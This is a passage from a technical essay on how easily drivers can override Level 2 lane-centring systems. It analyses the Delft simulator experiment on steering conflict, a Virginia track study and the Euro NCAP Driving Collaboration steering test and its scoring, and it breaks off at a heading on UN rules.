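The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* criticises the choice of participants. MIT recruited owners partly through online forums, where many members are fans of Tesla and may own its shares, and such people might drive especially well for a study that could vindicate the car. MIT screened the short-term drivers and trained them more thoroughly than a dealer would. (The writer discloses a personal dispute with Fridman, but these points stand without it.)

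The objection is weaker against a finding about yielding than against the finding about vigilance, because a torque threshold is the same for a fan and a sceptic. It still matters, because the two may steer differently. An experienced owner who knows how the system behaves will often take over early and with a firm grip. Someone with weak hands or little experience might meet resistance that the volunteers overcame without noticing.

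The software has also changed. According to Slashdot, fewer than a quarter of the cars had second-generation or later Autopilot hardware, and most of the miles were driven on older software versions. An update can change the override threshold, and a strict tester would then have to restart the count. If the 19,000 overrides were spread evenly over 20 versions that handled steering differently, each version would have 950, and the bound for each would be about 0.3%.

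Emergencies are even rarer. The Drive points out that the Autopilot data contained no crashes, and in Yang and colleagues' sample, evasive manoeuvres and swerves made up about 7% of Autopilot takeovers, at average speeds below 20 mph. A system may respond differently to a hard pull on the wheel at 70 mph, because some systems adjust their thresholds to speed. If only 20 of the 19,000 overrides were emergencies like that, and all were clean, the failure rate in such emergencies could still be as high as 14%, and adding thousands of gentle overrides before motorway exits would not lower that limit.

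Larger fleets would help with all of this. A presentation published by SAE International describes a study of 2,636 Super Cruise cars that sent back data remotely, and a planned study of 10,000 cars from the 2025 model year. Tesla's logs are far larger. Its page of safety statistics, *Article 39*, reports on driver-monitoring warnings across 513 million lane changes made by Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in North America. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would take three million overrides without a failure, so Tesla may well have enough data to do it, and to set separate bounds for hard steering at high speed and for each major software version.

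## The Delft simulator experiment

Studies of everyday driving rarely measure how hard a system pushes against its driver. In a simulator, researchers write the automation themselves, so they can continuously record its torque alongside the driver's. For a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology, George and colleagues built a system that regularly made a dangerous mistake. They recorded both torques while drivers corrected the mistake, and after each run they asked the drivers how much control they felt they had.

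### Overtaking with a faulty system

Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, mostly students and researchers, wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel with force feedback. Each run covered 1.4 km of a two-lane country road and lasted about 103 seconds. The car stayed at 50 km/h and had no pedals, so drivers could only steer. They repeatedly had to pull out to pass nine vehicles travelling the same way at 40 km/h, while five other vehicles came towards them.

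The automation followed a path that the researchers had recorded in advance. At one point in every automated run, this path would take the car into a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened. No warning sounded. This motorcyclist's position changed from run to run, and a second motorcyclist was in no danger, so drivers couldn't simply learn when to act. The researchers had told drivers that the system "may falsely detect objects" and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

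After four practice runs, each person drove once without automation, four times with shared control, and four times with traded control. In traded control, as described earlier, the automation lost its authority when the driver's torque exceeded 0.2 Nm and began to regain it only after the torque had stayed below that level for more than a second. Suryana, whose dissertation contains an earlier version of the study, describes the authority as an S-shaped curve between 1 and 0, so the handover is rapid but not instant.

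The experiment could show which measurements are associated with drivers' sense of control and whether those measurements would be useful for testing a real car, but it could not show whether a production car yields, because the researchers programmed this rule themselves. George and colleagues also kept both modes deliberately simple, without takeover warnings or any adaptation to the driver, so the comparison between them may not apply to better versions of either.

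### Calculating steering conflict

The study's main measure of disagreement between driver and car is steering conflict, which Suryana writes as

C = −τ_H × τ_A

where τ_H is the driver's torque and τ_A the automation's, with opposite signs for left and right. Only torques above 0.2 Nm count, which removes some of the noise. A positive result means that the two are pushing in opposite directions.

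If the driver applies 1.5 Nm to the left (+1.5) and the automation 0.8 Nm to the right (−0.8), both torques exceed the threshold and

C = −(1.5 × −0.8) = 1.2 Nm²

Some other combinations show how the measure behaves.

| Driver's torque | Automation's torque | Conflict | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 Nm | −0.8 Nm | 1.2 Nm² | Both push firmly against each other |
| +4.0 Nm | −0.3 Nm | 1.2 Nm² | The driver pulls hard, and the automation has nearly let go |
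| +1.5 Nm | −0.1 Nm | None | The automation's torque is below the threshold |
| +1.5 Nm | +0.8 Nm | None | Both push the same way |

The first two rows have the same conflict, although the automation has yielded much more completely in the second. Conflict therefore can't replace the completeness measure introduced earlier, which depends on the automation's torque alone. Conflict is better suited to finding the moments when driver and car work against each other, which a tester can then examine.

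George and colleagues average conflict over the whole run, which loses more detail. One second at 1.2 Nm² adds as much to the average as ten seconds at 0.12 Nm², but a driver would probably remember the first as a struggle and might hardly notice the second. They acknowledge that drivers seem to judge particular moments more than whole runs, and recommend measuring individual events in future.

The number also doesn't show why the driver and the system disagree. In *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems*, a simulation study partly funded by Toyota, Mbanisi, Kimpara and colleagues (2022) distinguish two causes. They may plan different manoeuvres, such as overtaking and staying behind, or the driver and the system may plan the same manoeuvre along different paths. In the simulations, conflict increased the modelled driver's workload and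 led to unsafe manoeuvres.

Mbanisi and colleagues also needed separate settings for tense and relaxed arms, because tense arms hold the wheel more stiffly. A driver who grips the wheel tightly will resist when the automation turns it, so the Delft measure will register some conflict even if the driver hasn't decided to steer anywhere.

### Which measurements matched drivers' ratings

After each automated run, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including whether they had sufficient control, whether the car understood their intentions, and whether they felt responsible. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between these ratings and the behaviour they recorded. For each rating, they fitted a statistical model that included all the behavioural measures and the control mode, and adjusted for some people's tendency to give higher or lower scores. Each coefficient below therefore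 describes one measure with the others held constant.

| Rating | Measure | Predicted direction | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car understood me | Conflict | Negative | −0.34 | 0.001 |
| I understood the car | Conflict | Negative | −0.13 | 0.20 |
| We were working together | Conflict | Negative | −0.11 | 0.31 |
| I had sufficient control | Reaction time | Negative | +0.24 | 0.014 |
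| I had sufficient control | Driver's peak torque | Negative | +0.04 | 0.67 |
| I felt responsible | Deviation from the car's path | Positive | −0.02 | 0.77 |

Only the first prediction held. Drivers felt less understood by the car in runs with more conflict. The coefficient appears to mean that each additional standard deviation of conflict went with a rating about a third of a point lower, a modest effect on a ten-point scale.

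With 15 tests, one success could easily be luck. If none of the links were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be

1 − 0.95^15 ≈ 54%

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of tests. With 15 tests, each p-value must be below about 0.0033. The conflict result passes, with a p-value of 0.001. It would still pass if the count included the study's eight comparisons between control modes, which would lower the limit to 0.0022. George and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests, but Suryana used stricter limits in a dissertation and also accepted only this link.

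The other 14 predictions could still be partly right, because a study of 24 people can easily miss weak links.

The confirmed link does not prove that the force on the wheel made drivers feel misunderstood. Conflict was probably highest when the car headed somewhere the driver didn't want to go, and the direction alone could have lowered the rating. Drivers' written comments support both explanations. One driver felt misunderstood when the car returned to its lane too early and nearly caused a crash, while another blamed strong resistance at the wheel. Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the car's intended path the same and varying only how hard the automation pushes.

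The car followed the same kind of fixed path for everyone and did not adapt to what the driver did, so it did not actually understand any driver. George and colleagues conclude that designers may be able to make drivers feel understood through careful tuning, without making the car more intelligent. Anyone who wants the car to yield would welcome less resistance, but a high rating for understanding would not show that the car responds to what its driver is trying to do.

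### Shared and traded control compared

The next table shows the difference between the two modes. A positive number means the value was higher in traded control. Differences in behaviour are in standard deviations, and differences in ratings appear to be in points on the ten-point scale.

| Measure | Traded minus shared | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | +1.33 | < 0.001 |
| Driver's peak torque | +0.57 | < 0.001 |
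| Number of takeovers | −1.37 | < 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision | −0.35 | 0.03 |
| Conflict | −0.10 | 0.42 |
| Rating: sufficient control | −1.03 | < 0.001 |
| Rating: felt safe | −1.17 | < 0.001 |
| Rating: the car understood me | −0.38 | 0.15 |
| Rating: felt responsible | −0.28 | 0.21 |

Shared control looks better on most rows, and George and colleagues suggest that it keeps drivers more engaged. However, the two largest differences in behaviour come partly from how they defined the measures. Reaction time ends at the first sign of conflict in shared control, but in traded control it ends when the automation's authority falls below a set level, which can happen only after the driver's torque passes the threshold. Some of the extra time in traded control may therefore be the system's delay rather than the driver's.

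The takeover counts have a similar problem, because the two modes count takeovers differently. In shared control, every new moment of conflict counts as a takeover. In traded control, a takeover counts only if the automation had regained authority since the last one, which takes more than a second. Three quick tugs on the wheel could count as three takeovers in shared control but only one in traded control, so a higher count in shared control is not good evidence that drivers were more engaged.

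The evidence that shared control was safer is also weak. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the motorcyclist if both kept the same speed and direction. In many runs the two were never on a collision course, so this time was infinite, and Suryana replaced it with a high value from the other runs. The difference between modes then had a p-value of 0.03, which would not be significant after a correction for eight comparisons.

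Surprisingly, conflict was about the same in both modes. In traded control, the automation is supposed to yield when the driver's torque reaches 0.2 Nm, which is also the threshold at which that torque starts to count towards conflict, so there should be little conflict except while authority is being transferred. These transfers may have involved a lot of force, which would fit a comment that the forces in traded control felt more invasive. Or the researchers may have recorded the automation's commanded torque before its authority was reduced. Anyone could check both explanations using the study's public data and analysis scripts.

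Drivers' higher peak torque in traded control doesn't necessarily mean that they met more resistance, either. Peak torque is a reasonable measure of the driver's effort but a poor measure of how much the automation yields, because the driver has to supply all the steering torque once the automation disengages. In shared control, the automation supplies some of that torque whenever it and the driver steer the same way.

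### Feeling in control and being in control

Drivers felt more in control under shared control, where the automation never fully withdrew, than under traded control, where a light touch gave them the steering completely. They rated their control about one point higher in shared control.

Drivers may have misjudged how much control they had, or they may have been judging something that a measure of completeness does not capture. Several disliked the abrupt takeovers in traded control and the effort of readjusting afterwards, and some said that constant access to the wheel in shared control made them feel in control. The second explanation is at least partly right, because drivers need a moment to stabilise the car after an abrupt handover.

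The result for reaction time is harder to explain in this way. George and colleagues expected drivers who reacted quickly to the failure to feel more in control, but the slower drivers felt more in control. They considered whether feeling in control had made drivers complacent, but this doesn't fit the finding that shared control had both the higher ratings and the faster reactions. They also suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, and that drivers notice the effect of a larger correction more.

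A third possible explanation comes from the model, which held the shortest time to collision constant and so compared late and early reactions that left about the same margin. Drivers who reacted late and still cleared the motorcyclist comfortably may have found the event easy. The p-value of 0.014 is not significant after correction for 15 tests, so this result is only a lead for further research.

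Two exploratory results, which George and colleagues had not predicted, are similarly tentative. The further drivers departed from the car's intended path, the less control they reported (−0.19), although they had presumably decided more of the route themselves. Within shared control, more conflict was associated with more felt control (+0.39). Drivers may get a sense of control from pushing against something and seeing the car respond. If so, a car that yielded instantly could feel less controllable than one that resisted a little.

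Whether or not these results are due to chance, a rating of control measures only a driver's perception. George and colleagues list this as a limit of the study, since drivers may feel in control when they have little ability or authority to change the outcome. Ratings of responsibility also measure only perception. They were fairly high in both modes, probably in part because the researchers had told drivers that they needed to intervene. Suryana concludes that recorded behaviour can show something about whether a car follows its driver's reasons, but that responsibility cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

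George and colleagues propose that manufacturers could use experiments like this one as evidence when they seek approval for a car. Drivers' ratings of how much control they felt would be weak evidence on their own that a system yields to the driver. However many drivers felt in control, an approval authority would also need measurements of the torque the automation applied when those drivers turned the wheel.

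The setting also limits the ratings, because a crash in a simulator hurts nobody and drivers may take more risks and feel safer than they would on a road. Many of the participants had little experience of automated vehicles, and each rating came from a single question. The lack of pedals matters particularly for overrides, because many drivers would brake as well as steer if their car swerved towards a motorcyclist.

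### Measuring conflict in a real car

Calculating conflict in a production car requires separating the driver's torque from the assistance torque, because the usual steering-column sensor mixes them together. *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (2015), an earlier simulator study, kept them separate by using a force and torque sensor between the steering wheel and its shaft, and setting the assistance torque through the current to an electric motor. A test team could put a similar sensor behind the wheel of a real car to measure the driver's torque.

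The automation's torque is harder to measure because in a typical car the same motor provides both power steering and lane centring. Suppose a driver steers left, power steering adds 3 Nm to the left, and lane centring applies 0.8 Nm to the right (invented figures). The motor produces the net torque, 2.2 Nm to the left. A tester who relied on the motor's current would conclude that the car was helping the driver and record no conflict, even though lane centring was opposing the driver. The tester therefore needs the lane-centring request itself, converted into torque at the steering wheel.

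Timing is also a problem if the calculation has to run while the car is moving. Suryana recorded the signals 50 times a second and averaged each one over a 0.4-second window centred on the moment being measured. Half of that window comes after the moment, so this method only works on a recording. A live version could average the previous 0.4 seconds, but its result would lag by about 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels 6 metres. Averaging also flattens short events, so a 2 Nm jerk lasting a tenth of a second would appear as only 0.5 Nm.

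A shorter window would reduce both problems but let through more road vibration, which was absent in the simulator. Because of this vibration, the 0.2 Nm threshold would probably also have to be higher on a real road. Most tests don't need a live result, since an engineer can record both signals on a drive and calculate conflict afterwards. A live result would be useful mainly to the car itself, for example to reduce its steering torque when conflict lasts too long.

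### Drivers who interrupt a correct manoeuvre

In the Delft experiment, the automation was wrong and the driver had to correct it. George and colleagues recommend that future studies examine the opposite case, where the automation performs better than the driver. In that case, a system that always yields to the driver could let them turn a safe manoeuvre into a dangerous one.

Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023), in *Do you trust me?*, studied a case of this kind on a test track in Virginia. Their car seemed to drive itself, but an experimenter in the back seat steered it with a second set of controls while adaptive cruise control managed the speed. The 36 participants, aged 30 to 75, knew that this person could take over if necessary, but the researchers presented the car as automated. Participants first spent about two hours in it on public roads, switching between manual driving, Level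 2 and a simulated Level 3 mode in which they didn't have to watch the road.

On the track, the participant's car followed another vehicle at 45 mph in the Level 3 mode. The vehicle ahead then braked or swerved, revealing a cardboard box in the lane. The participant's car did the opposite, either stopping before the box or steering around it. Both manoeuvres were moderate, at about 0.3 g, and the participant didn't need to do anything.

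| Response, among 34 people with usable video | Braking manoeuvre | Swerving manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 | 18 |
| Reached for the steering wheel | 6 | 5 |
| Took over | 1 | 1 |

Both drivers who took over pressed the brake, which ended the automation, and put their hands on the wheel. The driver in the braking group braked 3.0 seconds after the manoeuvre began, steered around the box into the next lane and stopped. The driver in the swerving group braked after 2.3 seconds, when the car was already changing lanes, and followed much the same path as the uninterrupted cars. That driver's braking reached 0.39 g, which is moderate but above the swerving group's average of 0.27 g. Britten and colleagues judged both interventions safe.

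Both interventions were safe, but with only two, the true share of unsafe interventions could still be as high as 78%, by the formula used earlier for clean overrides. Britten and colleagues cite simulator studies in which drivers had to take over during more critical manoeuvres, and often left their lane, hit an obstacle or braked too hard. The low rate of intervention is more informative, but because only 2 of 34 people intervened, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 20%. People might also have intervened more often without an experimenter in the back seat, whose presence may have reassured them.

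These results are not direct evidence of whether a machine yields, because the driver took over from a person's steering. They do help in choosing an override threshold. Britten and colleagues counted an intervention only when someone cancelled the automation with the brake or a button, and their training had emphasised the brake. If the car had used the Delft threshold of 0.2 Nm, a hand landing on the turning wheel could have cancelled the steering. Up to 5 of the 18 swerves might then have ended partway, most of them without the driver clearly deciding to take over.

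The test car recorded steering torque from the front and back seats separately, so the researchers could work out how many participants would have crossed any threshold. Safe-D's *Human Factors of Driving Automation*, a project page from the research centre that funded the study, describes the public dataset as covering drivers' responses and where they looked. Anyone who wanted to test different thresholds would probably have to ask the team for the torque records.

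## The Euro NCAP steering test

Euro NCAP, best known for its crash-safety star ratings, grades Level 2 systems separately. For these grades, a laboratory takes measurements like the Delft researchers' on a test track, using cars that people can buy. In the test, called Driving Collaboration, a steering robot turns the wheel while lane centring is on, and the laboratory records how much torque this takes and whether the assistance continues. The current rules are in Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (version 1.2, July 2026).

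### The pothole test

The first part imitates a driver who moves over within the lane to avoid a pothole. The car travels at an indicated 72 km/h (45 mph) in a marked lane 3.5 metres wide, with adaptive cruise control and lane centring on. Once the car has settled into a steady position, the robot turns the wheel one way, then the other, then back to the middle, following a single sine wave at 0.25 Hz. The movement takes four seconds, or 80 metres. The laboratory sets the size of the wave so that the car's tyre ends up 15 cm from the edge of the lane, give or take 5 cm.

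A full wave does not bring the car back to where it started. Steering left sends the car to the left, and steering right by the same amount only straightens it, so it finishes parallel to the lane but further over. In gentle driving, sideways acceleration is roughly proportional to the steering angle, and the distance moved is then

d = 2πA / ω²

where A is the peak sideways acceleration and ω is 2π × 0.25, or 1.57 radians per second. A car 1.85 metres wide has about 0.83 metres on each side in this lane, so it has to move about 0.68 metres. That requires a peak acceleration of only 0.27 metres per second squared, less than 3% of gravity. The cars in the Virginia track experiment swerved around the cardboard box about ten times as hard.

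A sensor measures the torque at the steering wheel, and a filter removes vibration above about 10 Hz. The laboratory takes the peak torque from the first half of the wave, while the robot is steering away from the middle of the lane, and averages the peaks from three runs. It then switches lane centring off, leaves cruise control on, and does three more runs.

The robot makes much the same movement in both sets of runs, so the tyres and the power steering should require about the same torque in each. The difference between the two average torques is therefore roughly what lane centring added. This comparison largely avoids having to separate two forces that come from the same motor, and the laboratory needs no access to the car's internal signals.

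### The partial lane change

The second part uses the same procedure with more steering, so that the tyre ends up 50 cm beyond the lane line. The same car moves about 1.3 metres sideways, with a peak acceleration of 0.52 metres per second squared. The turn signal stays off in both parts, so the only sign that the driver wants to move over is the movement of the steering wheel.

Halfway through the wave, the car has covered only half the distance. A car 1.85 metres wide is then still about 16 cm inside the line, and the laboratory has already recorded the peak torque. If the car pushes back only when the tyre crosses the line, that push does not affect the torque score.

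### How the points work

Driving Collaboration is worth 25 points, of which 5 are for override torque. Those 5 points depend on the torque with lane centring on and on the percentage increase over the torque with it off.

| Torque with lane centring on | Increase over lane centring off | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.5 Nm | Any | 5 |
| Above 2.5 Nm | Up to 33% | 5 |
| Above 2.5 Nm | 33% to 67% | 3 |
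| Above 2.5 Nm | 67% to 100% | 1 |
| Above 2.5 Nm | Over 100% | 0 |

If the pothole test and the partial lane change give different results, the worse one counts. The four cars below are invented.

| Car | Lane centring off | Lane centring on | Increase | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 Nm | 3.0 Nm | 50% | 3 |
| B | 1.0 Nm | 2.4 Nm | 140% | 5 |
| C | 1.0 Nm | 2.6 Nm | 160% | 0 |
| D | 4.0 Nm | 5.2 Nm | 30% | 5 |

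For car A, the increase is (3.0 − 2.0) / 2.0, or 50%. Car B has the larger increase, and its lane centring adds more torque (1.4 Nm, compared with 1.0 Nm in car A), but it scores higher because its total of 2.4 Nm is below the 2.5 Nm threshold. This scoring is defensible if the aim is to let the driver steer easily, since car B needs less torque in total. It is harder to defend if the aim is to avoid discouraging drivers from steering, because turning car B's wheel takes more than twice as much torque when lane centring is on.

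Tough, Grover and Avery, the engineers who developed the test, explain in *Safety Grading Scheme for Highway Assisted Driving Technology* that scoring the percentage increase leaves manufacturers free to give a car heavy or light steering. But a percentage alone penalizes cars with light steering, which is presumably why Euro NCAP later added the 2.5 Nm threshold. The threshold, however, makes scores drop abruptly. Car C needs only 0.2 Nm more than car B, or about one newton at the rim of a 38 cm wheel, and it loses all five points.

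The other 20 points are for override response. A car can earn them only if the torque with lane centring on is below 5 Nm, which rules out car D. It must also meet three conditions:

- In the pothole test, lane centring continues to assist throughout.
- In the partial lane change, lane centring may pause, but it must resume by itself once the car is back in its original lane.
- In a full lane change, lane centring must pause and then resume by itself in the new lane.

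Under Euro NCAP's wording, a car that fails any of these conditions gets none of the 20 points. The first condition is the strictest, because a system that pauses when the driver steers around a pothole fails it even if it resumes a second later. Euro NCAP does not specify a steering movement for the full lane change, so laboratories have more freedom in that manoeuvre than in the other two.

### Effect on the grade and the star rating

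The points for Driving Collaboration count towards a score out of 100 for Driver Engagement, which also covers the system's name and handbook, its status displays, and how it monitors the driver. A second score out of 100, Vehicle Assistance, covers how well the car controls its speed and steering. Euro NCAP then takes the lower of the two:

Assistance Competence = min(Driver Engagement, Vehicle Assistance)

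The idea is that a car which does more of the driving should also do more to keep its driver involved. A third score, Safety Backup, covers emergencies and failures. Euro NCAP adds it to the Assistance Competence score, and the total out of 200 determines the grade: 160 for Very Good, 140 for Good, 120 for Moderate and 100 for Entry.

The steering test can change a car's overall grade. Euro NCAP's *Tesla Model S Autopilot* (2025), a data sheet, gives the car 96.1 for Vehicle Assistance but 30.9 for Driver Engagement, including 1.0 out of 25 for Driving Collaboration. The car's Assistance Competence score is the lower of the two, 30.9. Adding 94.8 for Safety Backup gives a total of 125.7, which is graded Moderate. Full marks for Driving Collaboration would have raised the total to 149.7, which is graded Good.

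The same points can also make no difference. If a basic system scored 60 for Vehicle Assistance and 85 for Driver Engagement (invented figures), it could lose all 25 points for Driving Collaboration and keep the same grade, because its Driver Engagement score would still be 60. A buyer who wants to know whether a car yields to the driver should therefore look at the Driving Collaboration score.

Since January 2026, the test has also affected the star rating. The stars depend partly on how well a car monitors its driver in ordinary driving. A car that offers assisted driving, even as an optional extra, can earn points for this only if it scores at least 50% in both Driving Collaboration and the driver-monitoring part of its assisted-driving assessment.

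To pass Driving Collaboration, a car needs 12.5 of the 25 points, or 50%. Override torque is worth at most 5, so a car can pass only by earning the 20 points for override response. A car that earns them passes even if it scores nothing for torque. For example, it would pass if its wheel needed 2.0 Nm with lane centring off and 4.9 Nm with it on, an increase of 145%.

The first star ratings under the new rules came out on 8 July 2026. According to Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026), the BMW iX3 and the Zeekr 7GT both earned five stars. A five-star rating does not show that a car passed the steering test, because a car that fails it loses only one group of points.

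### From the 2018 trial to the current rules

The test began at Thatcham Research, a British car-safety research centre that worked with Euro NCAP. *An Assessement Approach to Assisted Driving Systems*, by Grover, Avery and Tough, describes a trial of ten cars on sale in late 2018. A robot moved each car half a metre sideways within its lane, first with assistance off and then with it on. Turning assistance on almost doubled the peak steering torque in the Tesla Model S, but raised it by less than 5% in the Mercedes, Audi, DS, Hyundai and BMW.

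The Tesla was also the only car whose steering assistance switched off completely when the robot steered, and stayed off until someone reactivated it. In the other nine cars, the assistance either stayed on or paused and then resumed shortly after the car returned to the middle of the lane. NHTSA later reported the same contrast between Tesla and other makers, but did not report any forces.

Euro NCAP turned the trial into a scored test in 2020 and has revised it several times.

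| Version | Steering movement | Torque score | Assistance pauses within the lane, then resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 trial | 0.5 m sideways | None | Noted but not scored |
| September 2020 | Wheel turned by 5 degrees | Percentage increase only | 10 of 20 points |
| September 2024 | Tyre to 15 cm from the lane edge | Percentage increase only | 10 of 20 points |
| March 2025 | The same, plus the partial lane change | Full points up to 2.5 Nm, otherwise percentage increase | No points |
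| July 2026 | The same | The same, with the worse of the two tests counting | No points |

In Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway Assist Systems Test & Assessment Protocol* (2020), a robot turned every car's steering wheel by the same angle. Five degrees moves a car with quick steering further than one with slow steering, so the cars moved by different amounts. By 2024, Euro NCAP had instead set the same final lane position for every car, which makes the results easier to compare.

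The 2020 and 2024 versions gave 20 points for response if assistance continued, 10 if it paused and resumed by itself, and none if the driver had to reactivate it. In March 2025, Euro NCAP dropped the 10-point score and added the lane-change conditions and the link to the star rating. Car B would have scored nothing for torque under the earlier rules because they had no 2.5 Nm threshold.

Since March 2025, laboratories have also left on the car's other lane-support functions, such as emergency lane keeping, if they are on by default. Previously, laboratories turned these functions off where possible. The test is now closer to what a driver feels on the road, but it is harder to tell whether a push at the wheel comes from lane centring. Euro NCAP does not specify whether the other functions stay on during the comparison runs. If they do, they could raise the torque in both sets of runs and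 make the percentage increase smaller.

The October revision of Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2025) lets the robot steer the car into position in the last two seconds before the manoeuvre if the lane centring cannot hold a steady enough line. This should make the runs more alike, but the robot's corrections might cause a very sensitive system to switch off before the measurement starts.

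### Recent grades

Euro NCAP graded nine systems in June 2025, before the 2026 rules took effect. The scores below come from Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025).

| Car | Assistance Competence | Safety Backup | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porsche Macan | 85% | 92% | Very Good |
| Toyota bZ4X | 83% | 89% | Very Good |
| Renault 5 | 73% | 92% | Very Good |
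| Kia EV3 | 74% | 88% | Very Good |
| XPENG G9 | 71% | 71% | Good |
| Mazda CX-80 | 62% | 79% | Good |
| Volvo EX30 | 62% | 72% | Moderate |
| MG ZS | 65% | 62% | Moderate |
| Tesla Model S | 30% | 94% | Moderate |

The Porsche and the Tesla are almost equal on Safety Backup but far apart on steering. Euro NCAP's *Porsche Macan* (2025) gives the Porsche 25.0 out of 25 for Driving Collaboration, compared with the Tesla's 1.0. Euro NCAP comments that the Tesla "resists driver steering input and then disengages". (Both data sheets also have a line about the system continuing to assist while the driver steers around an obstacle. In the Tesla's case this contradicts the score and the comment, so it is probably a standard caption.)

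These data sheets give points, not torques, but under the rules of the time, one point for torque meant an increase of between 67% and 100%. If the Tesla's one point was for torque, lane centring made the wheel at least two-thirds heavier to turn, which is consistent with the near-doubling in 2018. Seven years of software updates had apparently not changed the basic design.

Good lane keeping does not require strong resistance to the driver's steering. In the 2018 trial, the Tesla followed an S-shaped bend better than a Volvo V60, and Grover and colleagues associated its resistance with its high steering authority. The Porsche, however, must have scored at least 85 for Vehicle Assistance in 2025, because its Assistance Competence could not otherwise have reached 85%. It therefore combined strong assistance with full marks for letting the driver steer.

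Earlier results also varied widely. Tough and colleagues list 21 from 2020 to 2022, ranging from 101 points for the Peugeot 2008 and the Opel Mokka-e to 185 for the Mercedes EQE. They include a Polestar 2 that Euro NCAP graded Good after an over-the-air update. A grade applies only to the software in the car on the day of the test, and an update can make the steering better or worse without changing the car's name or appearance.

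### The American safeguard ratings

IIHS, which conducted the survey of owners, also rates the safeguards in Level 2 systems as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Most of its requirements concern whether the system monitors the driver and what it does if the driver stops responding. One requirement is that lane centring should not switch off when the driver steers within the lane.

The IIHS requirement is close to Euro NCAP's first condition for override response, and both are meant to keep drivers involved. But the IIHS requirement sets no limit on force, so a system that stays on and strongly resists the driver's steering could meet it. Euro NCAP would give that system few or no points.

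In the first IIHS ratings, from March 2024, only one of 14 systems, Teammate in the Lexus LS, was rated acceptable. GM's Super Cruise and one version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were marginal, and the other 11 were poor, including Ford's BlueCruise and both Tesla systems. These overall ratings are not a good measure of whether a system yields to the driver. GM's system was rated higher than Ford's, although only Ford's stays on when the driver steers within the lane.

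### Strengths and gaps

The test's great advantage is that a robot can put every car through the same manoeuvre, and another laboratory can check the result. Manufacturers may inspect the preparations, but Euro NCAP forbids them to change any setting that would influence the test.

The robot also steers differently from a person, because it holds the wheel to a set angle with whatever torque that takes, whereas a person pushes and sees how far the wheel turns. If a driver is pushing with 3.5 Nm when the lane centring suddenly stops resisting, the wheel may jerk and the car may swerve, but the robot continues its steering wave. The test can therefore miss the abrupt release that some Delft participants disliked in traded control.

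Peak torque records only the strongest resistance, so a system that resists at 3 Nm for a quarter of a second scores the same as one that does so for two seconds, although the second takes much more effort to override. The laboratory also does not score the delay before the system gives way, or measure how hard the car pulls back when the driver wants to stay near the edge of the lane, for example while passing a long line of parked lorries.

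The single test speed is a more serious limitation. Euro NCAP tests how well a car holds its lane at 80, 100 and 120 km/h, but tests how easily the driver can override the steering only at 72 km/h. Some systems change their override thresholds with speed, so a car could pass and still be much harder to override on a motorway. Adding override tests at 120 km/h would take little extra work, since laboratories already test the same cars on a track at that speed.

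Both manoeuvres are also very gentle, so they are good models of a driver avoiding a pothole but not of one who pulls the wheel hard because the car is heading for a motorcyclist. A torque threshold that makes it awkward to steer around a pothole might hardly matter in an emergency, because the driver would exceed it almost at once. But emergency functions may intervene against a sharp movement and not against a slow one. Driving Collaboration also does not test the brake or the accelerator, so it would not help to explain what happened in Katy.

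Three runs can show how a system normally behaves but can't rule out a rare fault, since three clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. This limitation matters less than it would in a road study, because the test measures the design of the steering, which should be much the same in every run.

Euro NCAP assesses clarity separately. It gives points for a sound or vibration when the car reduces its own assistance, for instance because something has blocked a sensor, but the scoring does not cover reductions that the driver causes by steering. These matter most here, because drivers apparently missed this change in the 111 crashes that NHTSA classed as inadvertent overrides. A laboratory could check for a warning of this change during the steering runs it already does.

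### Suspension and disengagement

The 2020 and 2024 rules rank suspension above disengagement. This looks odd at first, because both systems withdraw their command when the driver steers, and the one that disengages stays withdrawn for longer.

NHTSA's 111 cases are the best argument for preferring suspension, because a suspended system can resume after an accidental pull on the wheel. But the cases don't show how many of the crashes suspension would have prevented.

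A second argument is that drivers will steer less if they have to reactivate the system every time. The evidence for this, from the IIHS survey, is weaker.

A system that resumes automatically may repeat the mistake the driver just corrected. Suppose lane centring follows an old road marking towards a barrier and the driver steers away. If it resumes as soon as the driver's hands relax, it may follow the same marking again. If steering away switched it off instead, it could not do so until the driver turned it back on. Euro NCAP does not test for this, because the lane markings in its test are correct and the system's only error is not steering around an imaginary pothole.

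On balance, the old ranking was reasonable for small corrections within a lane. They are common, the system is usually working properly, and it is dangerous if the system stops steering and the driver doesn't notice. The ranking is harder to justify for a hard pull on the wheel, which more often means the driver thinks something has gone wrong. A better rule might require systems to resume after a gentle correction but stay off after a forceful one until the driver reactivates them.

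The current rule is harder to justify. A system that gives way completely at a light touch and resumes when the driver has passed the pothole would do well on force and completeness. But it now gets no points for response, and the car loses its driver-monitoring points in the star rating, just as it would if the system switched off altogether. A system that continues to assist at up to 4.9 Nm gets all 20 points. Euro NCAP's protocol gives no reason for the change, and neither the IIHS survey nor the Delft experiment shows that continuing to assist is safer than a brief pause.

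The distinction may also be hard to apply. Lane centring that reduces its torque almost to zero while the driver steers feels much the same as lane centring that pauses. Euro NCAP does not say how a laboratory should tell them apart, and the clearest difference may be whether the steering-wheel symbol on the dashboard stays green. If Euro NCAP published the measured torques, buyers and researchers could see how far each system gives way to the driver, whatever its display shows. They could also compare the results with the UN rules, which set legal limits on the force a driver may need to override the system.

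## The UN rules on driver override

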